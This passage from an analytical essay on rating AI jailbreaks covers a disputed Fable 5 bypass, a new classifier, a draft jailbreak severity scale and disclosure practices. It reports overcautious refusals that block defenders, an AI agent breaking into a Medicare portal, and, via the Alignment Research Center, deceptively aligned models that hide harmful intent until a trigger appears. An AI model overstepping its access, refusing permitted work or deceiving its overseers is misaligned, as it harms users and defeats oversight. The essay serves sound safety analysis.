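This is good evidence about the outputs in Amazon's report, but weaker evidence about the technique. A method that gets Fable 5 to find easy flaws in one program might get it to find hard ones in another. The obvious test is to apply the technique to code with flaws that Mythos 5 can find and other public models can't. Anthropic said the technique exposed no abilities unique to Mythos 5, but its account doesn't describe such a test.

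Dozens of security professionals sided with Anthropic and signed an open letter calling on the administration to "Free Fable", according to CyberScoop. Moussouris, one of the signatories, argued that defenders need the best models to find and fix flaws before attackers use them. Senator Mark Warner questioned the government's motives, citing its hostility towards Anthropic and its willingness to weaken other export controls. Neither argument shows that the bypass was harmless, and the order could have responded to a real problem even if its motive was bad.

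On June 26, the government let Anthropic restore access to Mythos 5 for some US organisations. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick cited "significant progress" in the negotiations and the company's commitment to work on standards for security assessments. The government lifted the controls on both models on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, described the result as a fragile truce.

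### What the new classifier changed

Before Fable 5 returned, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. Anthropic said what gets through isn't detailed enough to help an attacker. If that is wrong, the remaining cases matter a great deal, because an attacker can keep trying. The 99% figure also covers only "the specific technique" in the report, so it doesn't show whether the classifier stops new variants.

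When the classifier blocks a request, Opus 4.8 answers it instead. Since Opus 4.8 could find the same flaws and produce the same exploit demonstration, the classifier may not stop anyone from getting what Amazon's researchers got. It is useful for blocking uses of the technique that rely on abilities only Fable 5 has.

The classifier also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. Anthropic gave no figure for the increase. Anthropic already blocked many probably harmless requests as a safety margin, and had made this margin larger for Fable 5 than for earlier models. A jailbreak that unlocks only requests within this margin therefore permits work that Anthropic would have preferred to allow. This helps explain how Anthropic could call the bypass minor and still train a classifier to block it.

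The extra refusals also weaken security. Moussouris criticised "trigger-happy guardrails that shoot down defenders" and pointed out that flaws remain in software whether or not a model is allowed to look for them. If a blocked request would have led someone to repair a serious flaw, the refusal leaves that flaw open to attackers.

### A severity scale from 0 to 4

Security teams rate software flaws on a common scale, the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS). Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* draws lessons about jailbreaks from two decades of experience with CVSS and related systems. At the start of July 2026, Anthropic published an early draft of a similar scale, Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS), which it was developing with partners including Amazon, Microsoft and Google. A grader using CJS scores each jailbreak on four measures.

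| Measure | What it covers | Lowest scores | Highest scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far the jailbreak takes attackers beyond the tools they already have | It adds nothing | It produces expert-level work or greatly speeds up experts, with severe consequences if misused |
| Breadth | How many targets, tasks or kinds of attack it works on | One flaw | Many kinds of attack |
| Ease of weaponisation | The effort needed to turn the technique into a working attack | Skilled prompting and many retries | It works on the first or second try |
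| Discoverability | How easily an attacker can get hold of the technique | Months of specialist work, or a trusted finder keeps it secret | It is already public |

With $G$, $B$, $W$ and $D$ for the four scores, the initial level is

$$L_0=\begin{cases}0 & \text{if } G=0\\ \text{level for the total } G+B+W+D & \text{if } G>0\end{cases}$$

The levels run from CJS-0 (informational) through low, medium and high to CJS-4 (critical), and each is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. The grader can raise the initial level but can't lower it. Reasons to raise it include a jailbreak that the developer can't fix soon and a single output that is dangerous enough by itself, such as one that reveals a critical new flaw in widely used software.

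Adding the scores makes sense if each extra point multiplies the risk. If one point of breadth doubles the number of possible attacks and one point of ease doubles the share that attackers carry out, an extra point on each quadruples the expected number of attacks. Capability gain has a special rule because the other scores don't matter if attackers could do the same damage without the jailbreak.

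Anthropic illustrated this with Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used logging software that became public in December 2021. If someone had jailbroken a model into finding Log4Shell that month, when no other tool could, the capability gain would have been large, and the grader would have gone on to add the other three scores. If someone did the same today, the gain would be zero because every scanner detects the flaw, so scoring would stop at CJS-0 even if the jailbreak were public and worked every time.

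Mitchell (2026), in *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks*, reported a publicly shared prompt that switches off a model's safety behaviour across many offensive tasks. Anthropic rated it CJS-4, at the top of the scale. The prompt gets the full score for discoverability because it is public.

By Anthropic's account, the Fable 5 bypass would score zero for capability gain and therefore be rated CJS-0. But that score depends on whether the grader considers what the researchers obtained or the most an attacker could obtain by the same method. Anthropic's draft lists exploit development as high-risk work that Fable 5 should refuse, which makes the exploit demonstration harder to dismiss than the bug-finding. A grader who gave the bypass even one point for capability gain would have to count the other three scores too.

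Comparing each jailbreak with other available tools has another drawback. If ten companies sell equally capable models with equally weak safeguards, each can truthfully say that a jailbreak of its model adds nothing, because attackers could use one of the other nine. All ten jailbreaks get a rating of zero, even though the models together give attackers a new ability. FAR.AI expresses a similar concern in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, which describes frontier AI in its subtitle as "only as safe as its weakest model".

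In November 2026, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, proposed its own CVSS-style system for rating jailbreaks. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, 2026) lists the system's criteria as capability gains, scope and ease of deployment, which closely resemble three of Anthropic's measures. Because this proposal comes from an industry body instead of one developer and its partners, it may help companies rate jailbreaks consistently, but the Forum's members still have an interest in low ratings.

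### Developers grading their own failures

Rich Barton-Cooper, a research manager at the AI safety programme MATS, and Adam Gleave, who leads FAR.AI, consider developers' incentive to understate the severity of jailbreaks a serious problem. *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) argues that this incentive exists because developers like to advertise how well their models withstand testing. Developers also often grade reports by unpublished rules, and companies may disagree about whether the same finding is critical or barely important.

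Developers also decide what counts as a jailbreak. Daily Security Review's *Anthropic Disputes Jailbreak Claim Against Claude Fable 5* covers a separate dispute from the week of Fable 5's release. A researcher publicly claimed to have broken the model's safety controls, and Anthropic replied that the demonstration hadn't bypassed its classifiers. Both could be right, because a prompt can produce an answer that the model's training should have prevented without bypassing a classifier designed to stop something worse.

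Reporting a jailbreak can be difficult too. Barton-Cooper and Gleave found that only OpenAI and Anthropic offered specific ways to report one. For weapons-related jailbreaks, researchers must be accepted into a bounty programme and sign a confidentiality agreement. Anthropic's agreement covers even problems the company has already fixed, unless it consents to disclosure. A researcher who finds a jailbreak that works on several companies' models may therefore be unable to warn the other companies. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper emailed xAI about a universal jailbreak and included redacted evidence that the model had given instructions for a chemical weapon. The only response was an automatic reply.

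Google leaves jailbreaks out of its disclosure programme, arguing that fixing them takes "long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts", and relies on feedback buttons in its products instead. Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that some defences can block a whole class of jailbreaks based on a few examples. Even if Google is right that fixes take a long time, a researcher can't use a thumbs-down button to describe a jailbreak that works on hundreds of requests.

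In cybersecurity, Anthropic has met part of the criticism. Anyone can report a Fable 5 cyber jailbreak without signing a confidentiality agreement. They can also tell other affected companies, and publish the finding once they agree on the timing with Anthropic. The draft scale makes the grading rules public and bans lowering the calculated level, which limits one way to play down a result. But a developer that wants a low rating can still score capability gain low. Barton-Cooper and Gleave support the scale and want an independent expert to hear appeals. They also want statistics published on how often a company overrules the expert.

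They also propose an independent organisation that would receive reports, grade them, warn every affected company and set a deadline for publication. The CERT Coordination Center has done similar work for software flaws since 1988. FAR.AI, which tests models for many developers, might benefit from a larger role for outside testers, but that doesn't weaken the argument. The US government isn't an ideal grader either, since it gave Anthropic no detailed reasons when it restricted Fable 5. Outside graders need to publish their rules and reasons just as much as developers do.

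### Reasons to worry more

Even rare failures happen regularly when a model is used at a large enough scale. The Alignment Research Center points out that a model typically spends far more time in use than in training, so it could have a constant chance of acting catastrophically that is too low to show up in training but high enough to matter later. If that chance were one in 10 million per task, the model would have a 90% chance of completing a million training tasks without an incident, and a 99.995% chance of causing at least one over the next 100 million tasks.

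Publication has a similar effect on deliberate misuse, because someone who copies a jailbreak doesn't need the finder's time or skill. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite reports that the terrorist group Boko Haram trains members to jailbreak models for help with weapons and planning attacks, and that Russian cybercriminals have used jailbreaks. These reports show that dangerous groups are interested in jailbreaks, but not how much the models helped them.

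A single failure can do more harm when the model is an agent. When a chatbot gives harmful instructions, somebody still has to follow them, and may fail or change their mind. An agent can carry out the harmful step itself, as OpenAI's agent did when it broke into the Medicare portal with no attacker involved. An agent may also take many further steps before anyone reads what it has done.

The worst input may also stay undiscovered until it causes harm. FAR.AI's 1,500 combinations included no universal jailbreak for GPT-5.6 Sol, but Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that somebody using a different search found one that got the model to help with cyberattacks. The Alignment Research Center is concerned with inputs too rare for any practical search to find.

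The Center's main example is a deceptively aligned system, a harmful system that behaves well while it believes it is being trained and waits for a real opportunity to cause harm. Even if it recognises tests very well, it will probably mistake one for a real opportunity occasionally. The chance of this may be far too small for testers to observe, but it would still be much higher than the chance of a harmless system taking a complex catastrophic action by accident. A rough estimate of how likely a system is to act catastrophically could therefore be enough to tell the two apart.

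To estimate such a probability without finding a bad input, the Center proposes studying the model's internal structure. Suppose a catastrophic action requires 20 internal features to be active together, and each is active on 1% of inputs. If they are independent, the probability is

$$\left(\tfrac{1}{100}\right)^{20}=10^{-40}$$

A deceptive system might have a mechanism that activates all 20 at once. The probability would then be far higher, and a method that missed this mechanism would make the system look safe.

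The Center gives a simple example of how such a method can go wrong. A network calculates a complicated yes-or-no property of its input twice and outputs 1 if the two results agree. They always agree, so the true probability of a 1 is 100%. A method that models one layer at a time can lose the information that both results came from the same calculation. If it treats them as separate coin flips, it estimates 50%.

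The Center argues that even an accurate estimate for one input distribution may reveal very little about what happens in practice, where the inputs can be different. It considers a deceptive system that waits for a particular input, such as the solution to a cryptographic puzzle that the system expects somebody to solve. Testers who don't have the solution can't write that input, and almost any distribution they choose will give it a negligible probability. Once the solution is public, the system may easily encounter it.

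Adding random noise to the test inputs would make the distribution include more bad inputs, but most of them would be unrealistic. The Center hopes to estimate the input distribution as well as the AI system itself can, so that testers also account for any future input the system expects. Nobody has shown how to do this for a real model. The argument also doesn't show that current models contain such a trigger.

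### Reasons to worry less

Most successful jailbreaks probably add little to what attackers can already do. A search engine, a textbook or a less capable model may offer the same information without safeguards to defeat. This is the strongest point in Anthropic's defence of Fable 5, and it applies especially to finding software flaws. Anthropic argues that defenders generally gain more than attackers when someone finds and responsibly reports a flaw. A bypass that mainly helps people repair code could do more good than harm.

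A narrow jailbreak may also help with only one part of an attack. Someone who has found a flaw still has to write a working exploit, get into the target's network, avoid detection and steal something valuable. If Fable 5 helps with one of these steps and refuses the rest, the attacker needs other tools or skills to finish. This protects less well against attackers who already have the skills for the other steps.

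Attackers also face costs and may get caught. Anthropic aims to make universal jailbreaks very expensive to find, and it keeps Fable 5 customers' data for 30 days so that it can investigate attacks. When it discovers a jailbreak, it can update the classifier for everyone, so a copied prompt may soon stop working. A developer that lets people download its model can't do this, because it doesn't control the copies they already have.

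Finally, people can undo some kinds of harm. A bank can refund a fraudulent payment, and Replit's customer recovered his deleted database, but nobody can make people forget instructions for a weapon. The Alignment Research Center makes a related distinction between catastrophic outcomes, such as the destruction of all life on Earth, and outcomes that are only undesirable, such as a self-driving car hitting a pedestrian.

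### A frequent mild failure and a rare grave one

These arguments pull in different directions, and an invented example helps to show when each one matters. A chatbot handles a billion messages a day and has two faults. The mild fault gives bad advice that costs the user $20, and it occurs once in 100,000 messages. The grave fault helps someone to cause $100 million of damage, and it occurs once in a trillion messages. The expected harm per year from chance encounters is

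$$H_{\text{chance}}=N\,p\,h$$

where $N$ is the number of messages a year, $p$ is the average risk per message and $h$ is the harm per failure.

| | Mild fault | Grave fault |
|---|---|---|
| Expected failures per year | 3.65 million | 0.365 |
| Harm per failure | $20 | $100 million |
| Expected harm per year, chance only | $73 million | $36.5 million |
| With one deliberate use of the grave fault per year | $73 million | $136.5 million |
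| With ten deliberate uses per year | $73 million | $1.04 billion |

If all failures happen by chance, the mild fault does twice as much expected harm as the grave one, so the developer should normally fix the mild fault first. The grave fault would occur about once every three years on average.

Blind search makes little difference to this ranking. At a tenth of a cent per try, an attacker would expect to spend a billion dollars to trigger the grave fault once. But if a guided search can find the right input for $20,000, the fault's rarity in ordinary traffic no longer protects anyone. No one has much reason to search for the mild fault, so its expected harm stays the same. Deliberate misuse adds

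$$H_{\text{search}}=\lambda\,u\,g\,h$$

where $\lambda$ is the number of successful searches a year, $u$ is the number of harmful uses of each find before the developer blocks it, and $g$ is the share of the harm that attackers couldn't have caused without the model.

If $g$ is 1, one successful search and one use per year would reverse the ranking, and even one deliberate use every two years would be enough. If the attacker publishes the input and ten people use it before the developer responds, the grave fault becomes about 14 times as harmful as the mild one.

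The same formula shows how much the reassuring arguments lower the grave fault's total. If monitoring stops nine out of ten searches that would otherwise succeed, and each input found is used once, the total falls to $46.5 million and the mild fault is worse again. With ten uses per input, the total is $136.5 million even with that monitoring. If other tools could have produced 95% of the harm, $g$ is 0.05. One successful search with ten uses then adds only $50 million instead of $1 billion, but the grave fault is still worse than the mild one.

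Real developers don't know these numbers. A million test messages without a grave failure would only show that the failure rate is probably below 3 in a million, three million times the rate in the example. At that upper limit, the expected harm would be about $110 trillion a year, roughly the output of the world economy. The test would be far too small to decide which fault to fix first. Estimates of $\lambda$ are no better, because they depend on attackers who may not have started yet and on search methods that nobody has invented.

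The answer also depends heavily on the worst harm the developer considers possible. If the grave fault could cause $1 trillion of damage instead of $100 million, chance encounters alone would have an expected cost of $365 billion a year, and the developer should fix it first even if no attacker ever looks for it. Dollar averages are a poor guide to an event that would leave nobody able to recover, because they work best for losses that people can absorb.
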